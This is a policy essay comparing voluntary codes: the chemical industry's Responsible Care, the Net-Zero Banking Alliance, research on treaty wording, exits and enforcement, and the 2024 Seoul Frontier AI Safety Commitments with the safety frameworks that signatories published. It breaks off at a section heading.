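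The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care and made the programme a condition of membership. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a 2013 draft study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, dates the programme's adoption to 1988. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) dates it to October 1989, when the members ratified the programme.

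Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Members had to set up procedures, but they chose their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could comply by redesigning a production line or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

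Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently broke the code, but it had never expelled one. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrict competition, limits the penalties they can impose on one another.

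King and Lenox wanted to know whether a programme like this could work through peer pressure, shared values and the exchange of good practice, or whether companies would join for the reputation and then do little. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which American plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned roughly a third of the plants.

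Comparing raw tonnage would have been misleading, so King and Lenox made two adjustments. First, they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the smallest spill of each that companies must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. Second, they estimated each plant's normal emissions that year from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. They then compared how much members and non-members improved each year.

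Large firms, well-known firms and firms that were dirtier than others in their branch were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the usual spread in firms' yearly changes.

King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any fixed differences between members and non-members. Members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test is weak because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, but poor evidence that it slowed them down.

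The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were, and that members may already have made the easiest reductions.

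### Later studies and outside certification

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants over a longer period, 1988 to 2001. They tried to correct for dirtier firms choosing to join by using factors that affect a firm's decision to join but should not affect pollution at a particular plant. They estimated that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, equal to about four years of reductions at the industry's average of 4% a year.

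The same two economists reached the opposite conclusion about safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%. Matching members' plants with similar ones outside the programme gave a reduction of only 0.66. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. If so, the code worked better where companies already had a reason to follow it.

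In 1996 the association added a voluntary review by peers. In 2002 it announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member's management system. Vidovic and colleagues explain that by then laws covered 75% of the code's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so following the code no longer set a company apart. The association launched certification in 2005, gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits, and required renewal every three years. Companies could also get a combined certificate that covered ISO 14001, so the association absorbed part of a rival standard instead of competing with it.

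King took some credit for this. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that the industry resisted his findings at first, then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a way to discipline members. He thought his more recent research showed some benefit, but that work came out in 2005, too early to cover much of the certification period.

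Two later studies of the 2005 change found no clear effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at members' plants and other chemical plants before and after 2005, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants. Neither result rules out a small benefit, which would be hard to detect for accidents because they are rare.

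Certification's small effect isn't very surprising. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but they did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company could pass every audit with modest goals. Outside inspection of vague obligations may add credibility without changing much else.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. The institute has twice shown its assessments to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case then ordered a shutdown. Operators who ignore the institute therefore risk losing their income. But nuclear power also differed from the chemical industry in other ways, such as having few companies and little price competition, so the regulator may not be the only reason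 for the institute's success.

Responsible Care is still in use and has recently become more uniform. Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026) reports that Canada's chemical association is adopting the American certification model as the only one open to its members. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) claims that the intensity of members' sulphur oxide emissions has fallen 39% since 2017, but without a comparison to non-members, it is unclear how much the programme contributed.

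### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Forty-three banks launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 21 April 2021, with staff from the United Nations Environment Programme Finance Initiative (UNEP FI). In the alliance's *Commitment Statement* (2021), each bank promised to bring the emissions from its operations, lending and investments to net zero by 2050, consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Net zero means removing at least as much from the atmosphere as is emitted. Banks also had to set targets for 2030 or sooner, starting with the most polluting sectors. They could depart from the detailed guidelines if they gave their reasons, an approach known as "comply-or-explain".

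The statement did not say how quickly a bank had to stop financing new fossil fuel projects. The campaign groups ShareAction and Urgewald soon published evidence of lending that seemed inconsistent with net zero. UNEP FI replied that many members had joined only months earlier and that claims of breach were "premature". The text could support both the campaigners' view that the promise covered a bank's current lending and the alliance's view that it began with setting targets.

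The member banks controlled the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's rules. Under its *Governance arrangements* (2023), each bank had one vote, and changing the commitment or guidelines required two-thirds of the votes cast, with at least half the members voting. With 143 members, a vote needed at least 72 banks, so 48 could in theory have rewritten the rules at a week's notice. The alliance updated these arrangements in March 2024, so the threshold may have changed before later votes.

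If a bank fell short, the secretariat would agree a plan with it and could allow up to six more months. The steering group, made up of 12 banks and a UN representative, could then declare it inactive for another six months or remove it from the list of members. A bank could also leave with only a week's notice and the alliance would take its name off the same list, so the worst penalty for breaking the rules had much the same result as leaving voluntarily.

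The members first tightened the rules. BusinessLIVE's *UN-backed bank group seeks to avoid departures with new climate guidelines* (March 2024) described a proposed update as a compromise meant to keep banks from leaving while American politicians attacked climate-conscious finance. UNEP FI's *NZBA member banks vote in favour of adopting updated guidelines* confirms that the update kept the 1.5°C limit. The update also extended the commitment to capital markets, the business of helping companies sell bonds and shares.

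Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase all left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between late December 2024 and early January 2025, according to ESG Dive (2025). Canadian banks followed. On 15 April 2025 the alliance dropped its requirement that members align their financing with 1.5°C and adopted the wording of the Paris climate agreement, "well below" 2°C while "striving for" 1.5°C. ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C* reports that members voted overwhelmingly for the change.

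The Net-Zero Banking Alliance weakened the language throughout its *Guidance for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2025), which "recommended" targets, "encouraged" members to use the guidance and disclaimed any binding obligation. It offered an independent review to any bank that asked for one. The Science Based Targets initiative, which publishes a climate standard for financial institutions, kept the 1.5°C goal, so a bank that wanted the stricter rule could still find it there.

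The concession did not bring the American banks back, and Triodos, a Dutch bank and committed member, resigned the same day because the new rules fell short. According to its own statement, the alliance paused its work on 27 August and asked members to vote on replacing the membership body with a set of guidance. They agreed, and the alliance, which had nearly 150 members at its peak, closed on 3 October 2025.

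### Antitrust, politics and cost

American critics argued that banks that jointly cut off funding to oil and coal companies could be breaking antitrust law. The alliance had seen this risk early, and its 2023 rules forbade members to coordinate their strategies in ways that restricted competition and let each bank decide whether to follow the guidance. But the same rules let a committee of competing banks remove a member that fell short, and critics could cite that as evidence of a real agreement.

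Robert Pitofsky argued in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, that the authorities should not block well-intentioned self-regulation through rigid readings of the law, but should punish codes that exclude innovative rivals or hide an agreement to restrict competition. Only a court can settle whether a particular code breaks antitrust law, and a cautious bank might prefer not to pay for the case even if it expected to win.

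Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) attributes the first departures to fear of antitrust suits, and Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) also mentions the allegations by American lawmakers. According to ESG Dive, some banks avoided investigations by Republican state attorneys general after they left. Those banks therefore benefited immediately from leaving, whether or not the claims would have succeeded.

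The antitrust claims are hard to separate from politics because politicians were making them. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) dates the alliance's losses from Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024. The six big American banks left before he took office on 20 January 2025, so they were not responding to his administration's actions, though they may well have been anticipating them. American politicians had been attacking the alliance since at least March 2024, when those banks were still members. The election seems the most likely explanation for the timing, since it made an old legal threat more credible.

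The cost of meeting the targets looks like a weaker explanation. If it had driven the banks out, they would probably have dropped their own targets too. The Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* (2025) reports that Wells Fargo dropped its targets but the other five kept theirs. Singapore's three big banks also continued with their plans after the alliance closed. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a bank can keep a 2050 target while doing little to meet it. The Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group, judged the remaining targets inadequate and noted that the banks were still financing new fossil fuel projects. The 2024 extension to capital markets would also have most affected banks with large bond and share businesses, which all six had.

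The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a similar group for fund managers, had the same trouble but kept its name and organisation by giving up the promise that members had originally joined to make. It suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. In October, the month the banking alliance closed, it announced that it would no longer ask members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

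## What research says about ambiguity, revision and enforcement

The Declaration and the other three codes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature. Political scientists and management researchers have studied wording, revision and enforcement separately, often with data on dozens or hundreds of treaties, organisations or factories. Much of this work concerns governments, which answer to voters rather than customers and shareholders, so its results may apply only partly to companies.

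### Firm and flexible wording

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made a well-known case for looser agreements in a 2000 article on hard and soft law. Hard law binds states, uses precise terms and lets a third party, such as a court, interpret them. Soft law is weaker on at least one of these points. It is easier to negotiate and leaves governments more freedom, so more of them will sign, and they can learn how a rule works before they tighten it. On this view, a vague clause changes behaviour less than a precise one would, but in the same direction. Abbott and Snidal illustrated the theory with examples from fields such as trade and arms control, but acknowledged that these did not truly test it.

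The opposing view is that vague wording lets parties sign without agreeing and then act on their own readings. Some weak agreements may never have been meant as a first step. *Deflective Cooperation*, an article on Cold War talks about conventional weapons, argues that governments may set up a weak institution to save face when they face international pressure to create one but disagree about whether it is worth having.

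Either view is hard to test because negotiators tend to save vague wording for the clauses they find most difficult. If states obey precise clauses more often, that may simply be because those clauses ask for less. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, got around this problem by studying an agreement whose drafters had little chance to match the wording to the difficulty of each clause.

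The agreement was the Paris Principles of 1991, guidelines for national human rights institutions, the public bodies that monitor how a government treats people. Fifty people from 35 countries, few of them representing governments, met in Paris for three days. Four participants, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, wrote a draft behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged in 1993, without a vote. The drafters knew little about the human rights ombudsmen of Latin America, so they left out or played down features common there. Whether a feature got firm wording was therefore partly accidental.

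Linos and Pegram recorded 22 design features of the institutions in 107 countries. The Principles firmly recommend eight of these, including the power to advise on legislation, usually with the word "shall". They recommend another nine, including the power to compel testimony, in flexible language that is vague, optional or conditional. They omit the other five, which include protection from dismissal without cause. Institutions founded before the Paris meeting had 63% of the firmly worded features and 64% of the flexibly worded ones. The minutes show about as much controversy over both groups, and experts later rated them equally hard to implement.

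Linos and Pegram estimated that, in countries that founded an institution after the meeting, the institution had a 55% chance of having a given feature if the Principles omitted it and a 74% chance if they firmly recommended it. They found that features recommended flexibly were no more likely to appear than omitted ones. They then compared these newer institutions with older ones.

| Wording of the recommendation | Democracies, before and after 1991 | Authoritarian states, before and after 1991 |
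|---|---|---|
| Firm | 65%, then 76% | 65%, then 81% |
| Flexible | 65%, then 64% | 64%, then 44% |

(The figures are the estimated chance that an institution had a feature of that kind.)

Flexible wording seems to have made authoritarian states less likely to include a safeguard. Linos and Pegram argue that a government that wants international approval with little effort will do what outsiders can easily check and do less about the rest. In their case studies, politicians cited the flexible wording as a reason to leave out safeguards that were normal in their region.

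The comparison over time is weaker than the comparison between clauses, because the earlier and later groups contain different countries, and only 30 of them were authoritarian. Features that the Principles never mentioned also became rarer in authoritarian states, though not by a statistically significant amount, so these governments may have wanted weaker institutions anyway. The study also groups ambiguous clauses with optional ones, which can be clear. Still, the Principles were not binding, so they resemble a voluntary code more than most treaties do. If the result carries over to the Declaration, its 2004 note, which let sponsors offer "other appropriate care" instead of the drug, may have had little more effect than saying nothing would have.

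For *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2021) commissioned opinions from 450 trained legal professionals, randomly varying how new the technology was, how precise the law was and which political incentives applied. Canfil argues that one kind of flexible wording leads lawyers to agree even about unprecedented technology, while another kind leads to disputes, and that trying to remove all ambiguity can make a rule harder to apply to new inventions. For example, a ban on "toxic chemicals" would probably cover a newly invented poison, but a list of named substances would not. A ban on "excessive" quantities would invite argument over any chemical, old or new.

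### Expiry dates and exits

Most treaties allow for changing circumstances. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a book on treaty design, describes a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The typical agreement expires on a fixed date. Over 80% of the economic agreements do, and just over half of the environmental ones. The average agreement also has a withdrawal clause.

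Koremenos argues that governments choose these terms deliberately. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she treated an expiry date as protection for a government in case the deal turned out badly for it. She predicted that governments would use expiry dates more when they were less sure of the future and more averse to risk, and less when the dates were burdensome. Data from a random sample of agreements supported this.

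An expiry date also makes it harder for a party to stay with an old version. The Declaration has no end date, so a regulator can keep using one without deciding anything. When an agreement expires, the old text lapses for every party unless they agree to renew it. The risk is that they fail to agree and are left with no text.

A member that cannot get the text changed may leave. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas summarise their study of 488 exits since 1914, drawn from data on 198 countries and 534 organisations. They gathered the cases mainly from news reports and tested the patterns statistically. About four-fifths of the exits were withdrawals, and the rest were suspensions by the organisation. There have been three or four withdrawals a year, with no recent increase.

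According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, leaving an international organization is usually a last attempt at bargaining. Countries are more likely to leave when their preferences have diverged from other members', or when they are losing power and expect less influence later. By some calculations, they carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, negotiated lower costs and stayed. About half of the countries that do leave come back. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and rejoined it twice, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

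Some of this fits the codes. The FDA and Brazil were both outliers on placebos, in opposite directions, and the Canadian Medical Association eventually returned to the World Medical Association. But one state's exit rarely sets off others, whereas six large American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance within a few weeks.

The difference may lie partly in the notice period. Most international organisations make a departing member wait between six months and a year, during which the others can offer concessions or its government can change. The banks had to give only a week's notice. Huikuri (2023), a working paper on exit clauses, gives the example of the Paris climate agreement. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement's rules delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. The country rejoined under his successor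 107 days later.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more likely to sign environmental agreements with relatively long notice periods for withdrawal. One plausible reason is that each state can then rely more on the others. Notice periods do nothing about freezing, however, because an adopter that freezes never formally leaves.

An exit also does not usually destroy an organisation. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) casts doubt on a general link between withdrawals and an organisation's death, but finds that the risk rises when founding members leave. The remaining members may even agree more easily.

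### When high compliance means little

Studies in the early 1990s found that states mostly kept their treaties without much enforcement. The studies attributed breaches largely to unclear wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and concluded that advice and better information were more effective than punishment. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom objected that states may choose treaties that are easy to keep.

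Downs and colleagues compared this to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than one that has kept them, because it has switched to easier music. A school board member who overlooked the switch might conclude that rehearsals are useless. Musical difficulty here corresponds to what they call the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

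In a model of two countries that each charge a 100% tariff, both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With the assumed values, two periods of punishment were enough to protect a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment could not protect a cut of more than about 37%. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but deeper cuts need stronger punishment in any model of this kind.

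Their historical evidence is mixed. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and its successor would have let the total number of weapons rise by 50–70%. The early cuts under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, were mostly cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Trade agreements, however, became deeper as enforcement became stronger. Under the older trade rules, a country could block a ruling against itself, and the members authorised retaliation only once. Under the World Trade Organization, a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it.

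Downs and colleagues have a harder time explaining the treaties that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles in the late 1980s and cut conventional forces in Europe, because these were deep but had little enforcement. They reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so it is unclear how much it would have disarmed without them. That is fair, but every estimate of depth has the same problem, including those that support their argument.

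The objection applies with some force to voluntary codes. Regulators who agree on informed consent and independent review may be following the Declaration, or doing what their own laws require. A chemical company could satisfy Responsible Care with reductions it had already planned. Telling the difference requires estimating what each adopter would have done without the code, then looking at the clauses that asked for more.

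Counting written penalties is also an unreliable way to measure enforcement. In Koremenos's sample, almost half of the economic and human rights agreements had formal punishment provisions, and far fewer of the security agreements did. But Koremenos (2014) argues that states sometimes leave punishment out of an agreement on purpose and punish violations informally instead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, has no punishment provisions, whereas the international coffee agreements of the 1960s had very detailed ones.

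### Self-regulation under scrutiny

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American plants that fell under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which kept their promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful but could not replace ordinary enforcement.

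A companion paper by the same researchers, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that plants that committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of these plants. Both effects were strong among plants with clean records, but the paper found no evidence of either among plants with bad records.

These results suggest that a hook works best as steady observation, and that a promise a company makes to escape punishment is worth less. Regulators presumably threaten the plants they trust least, so the results don't fully separate the effect of a threat from differences between the companies. They are still more encouraging than the studies of Responsible Care, perhaps because these plants faced a government regulator and not only a trade association.

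A hook might also drive adopters away. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested this for states in several ways and found no systematic link between tough enforcement and withdrawal. But states that dislike strong enforcement can refuse to join, or weaken the rules during negotiation, so a strict organisation's members are mostly states that accepted its strictness. Parties to a voluntary code often have no such choice, because a regulator or court can attach a hook long after they adopt it.

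### Five predictions

The research and the four codes suggest five predictions. These can be tested, if only roughly, against the AI commitments made since 2023, but not against the codes, which helped to produce them.

| Feature | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Adopters' practice will vary more under ambiguous clauses than under firm ones, and the difference will last until somebody rewrites the clause | Within a few years, adopters settle on similar practice under an ambiguous clause that nobody has rewritten |
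| Revision procedure | Adopters that cannot block an unwelcome revision will freeze or leave; adopters that control the text will weaken it and stay | Outvoted adopters promptly take up a revision they opposed, or adopters in control tighten a code as it becomes harder to follow |
| Enforcement hooks | When a clause gains a hook, compliance with it will rise, and so will attempts to reword it or escape from it | Compliance does not change, or adopters accept a costly new hook without trying to change the text or leave |
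| Rival standards | Adopters will leave more often where a regulator, customer or investor already accepts another text in place of the code | Adopters leave with no accepted alternative, or stay with a demanding code when an easier one is accepted |
| Unequal cost | Adopters that lose most from a clause will be the first to freeze, seek a change or leave | Adopters that lose little go first |

Abbott and Snidal would presumably expect the first prediction to fail, since their case for soft law relies on parties learning from experience. A fair test has to compare clauses that cost about the same to follow, because otherwise a difference in practice might come from the cost rather than the wording.

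Responsible Care fits the prediction about revision badly, because its members controlled the text and still accepted outside audits, though the audits may not have burdened them much. The banks also tightened their guidelines in 2024 before weakening them a year later.

The prediction about hooks holds only if both good compliance and conflict follow, and the conflict should start around the time an outsider attaches the hook or begins to use it. If either result alone counted as support, the prediction would be hard to disprove. The studies of American plants support the part about compliance. The evidence on states goes against the part about conflict, although the FDA's exit shows that even an agency that enforces a code may drop it when it dislikes the new text.

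An adopter's own policy cannot count as an accepted rival standard, because almost anyone who leaves a code can write a policy. By that rule, the American banks that kept only their own targets are evidence against the prediction.

Cost is the easiest of the five to misjudge. It includes legal and political risk, as it did for the banks. It can also fall on people an adopter represents, as Brazil believed the risk of placebo trials fell on its patients. The estimate has to come before the split, from facts such as the revenue at stake or the number of trials affected, because afterwards it is always possible to find some reason the code was costly for the party that left.

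## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the signatories' record

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the AI industry's nearest equivalent to the Declaration of Helsinki. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul. Like the Declaration, they are voluntary, but they also have a list of signatories and a deadline, so outsiders can check whether each company has kept some of its promises.

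Sixteen companies signed at the start, nine of them American and the others from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, according to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In it, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

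### What the companies promised

Each signatory promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they had chosen them, and to give examples. They also promised to describe what they would do when a model reached a threshold. "In the extreme", they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

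The companies also promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They promised to tell the public how they carry out their commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share the details they withhold with trusted bodies such as their home governments. A separate paragraph lists good practices, such as protecting unreleased models from theft and paying outsiders to find flaws.

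### The words left to each company

Suppose a company sets a threshold at the point where a model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and tests suggest that its new model has reached that point. The company can add a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and release the model if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. The promise to hold a model back applies only if the company decides that no safeguard would be enough. If the company later decides that the threshold is too strict, it can raise it, because the signatories' approaches "may evolve", and it only has to explain the change publicly.

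The commitments do not define "severe", "intolerable" or "adequately". A company can base its thresholds on estimates of risk or on a model's abilities, safeguards or expected use, so two companies' thresholds may not be comparable. The commitments state that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but not who would assess it. Governments are to have a say in the thresholds "as appropriate". At the end of the summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the companies' promises did not depend on the result.

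The scope of the commitments is also open to interpretation. They cover only frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under a strict reading, this definition covers very few models at any time, and a company a few months behind its rivals could conclude that none of its models qualify.

The signatories seem to have read the text differently from the start. In the press release, the chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere named misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns. The head of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, welcomed agreement on "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous. Only the second kind of harm is clearly what the commitments mean by severe risk.

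Nobody is responsible for judging whether a signatory has kept its commitments. There is no secretariat, complaints procedure or penalty, whereas even the Net-Zero Banking Alliance could remove a bank from its list. There is also no procedure for amending the text. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records a single update, on 7 February 2025, which added new signatories. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. They signed three days before the Paris summit began.

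The Seoul commitments have 20 signatories, and their text has never changed, so no company can keep following an older version. The commitments can still fracture if the companies' own frameworks diverge, or if some signatories publish nothing and remain on the list.

### Who published a framework

METR (2025) listed twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the same twelve. All of them are Seoul signatories, which leaves eight of the 20 signatories without a published framework.

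Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored the twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The table combines their scores with the publication record. For companies that had published nothing, it gives the date of the latest check.

| Signatory | First framework | Score, 2025 | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 34% | |
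| OpenAI | December 2023 | 33% | |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 20% | |
| Naver (South Korea) | 2024 | 10% | |
| Magic | 2024 | 11% | Signed in February 2025 |
| G42 (UAE) | Early 2025 | 24% | SaferAI helped to write it |
| Meta | Early 2025 | 21% | |
| Amazon | Early 2025 | 18% | |
| Microsoft | Early 2025 | 18% | |
| Nvidia | Early 2025 | 16% | Signed in February 2025; does not state how often it will test |
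| xAI | Early 2025, as a draft | 16% | Final version August 2025; does not state how often it will test |
| Cohere (Canada) | Early 2025 | 8% | Leaves out nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks; does not state how often it will test |
| Mistral (France) | None by June 2026 | | |
| Zhipu, now Z.ai (China) | None by June 2026 | | |
| Inflection | None by December 2025 | | |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | None by December 2025 | | |
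| MiniMax (China) | None by December 2025 | | Signed in February 2025 |
| 01.AI (China) | None by December 2025 | | Signed in February 2025 |
| IBM | Not on METR's list, December 2025 | | |
| Samsung (South Korea) | Not on METR's list, December 2025 | | |

Three of the original 16 signatories already had a framework when they signed, or had published one days earlier, so the promise to publish required nothing new of them. Seven of the other 13 published, and the timing suggests that the promise made a difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025, and METR had listed all twelve by March. Seven frameworks therefore appeared within about three months of one another, around the deadline. Some of those companies might have published anyway as the practice spread, but probably not all at once.

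The list then stopped growing. Nothing happened to the companies that missed the deadline, and publishing a framework late would have drawn attention to the delay. Neither Inflection nor Mistral had published a framework by the dates in the table. Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in the Seoul press release that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit, and Mistral is based in Paris, where the summit took place.

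Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. American companies may face more scrutiny from journalists and campaigners, and several of them build the most capable models. The promise to publish a framework had no exception for companies behind the frontier, though IBM and Samsung could argue that they build no frontier models.

Mistral promised to publish a framework, but it may have given one only to a regulator. It has signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office.

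### What the twelve frameworks commit companies to

It is harder to judge whether the twelve kept their other promises. In February 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original 16 had failed to meet every component of the commitments, and named Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta had published a framework and xAI a draft, and Stelling and colleagues count both as having kept the promise to publish. The two groups applied different standards, and it isn't clear from the text of the commitments which is right.

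Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The median score was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so stricter frameworks were evidently possible.

These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul text, which asks for less than the nuclear industry does, but some of the criteria are similar to its main clauses. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which is roughly the purpose of a threshold. Most used discretionary wording about major steps such as pausing development, and often did not make clear who would decide. Several measured their risks relative to competitors' models. If each company allows itself whatever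 risk its rivals already take, all of them can become less careful without any breaking its own rule.

Cohere's framework is the clearest case of a narrower document. It excludes the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves because Cohere considers research on the likelihood of such harm too immature. Few of the others explained their omissions at all. The Seoul text does not list severe risks, so Cohere did not clearly break it.

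The ranking is only a rough guide. G42 came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped write, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas SaferAI gave them 21% and 20%. SaferAI scored only the frameworks, while AI Lab Watch also considered research and other evidence of what companies do.

### The Chinese companies' parallel promises

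Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic text called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares this text with the Seoul commitments and finds some identical wording. Both include testing for severe threats, openness about what models can and cannot do, and an internal organisation responsible for safety.

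The Chinese text has more on protecting data and infrastructure, and includes a line on open-source models, which matter more to Chinese companies. The Seoul text centres on red lines and on what a company will do if a model crosses one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted AI to help the economy. A Chinese company that signed only the domestic text therefore did not take on the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, the promise not to develop or deploy a model that crosses a red line.

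The domestic promises may still carry more weight in China. An industry alliance guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology organised them with a think tank under the same ministry. Singer points out that an earlier pledge by the alliance became a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the same happens here, the government will be able to enforce the Chinese text, which nobody can do with the Seoul one.

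None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul text had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). That winter the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies on safety, reported that Zhipu had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk. The next edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), found no published framework as of 3 June 2026.

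The 2026 edition still gave Zhipu a D- for its safety framework, because it gives Chinese companies credit for the regulations they work under. Mistral, which also had no framework, got an F. DeepSeek got an F too, but it has not signed the Seoul text, so it has not broken a promise to publish a framework.

### Disputes over missing safety reports

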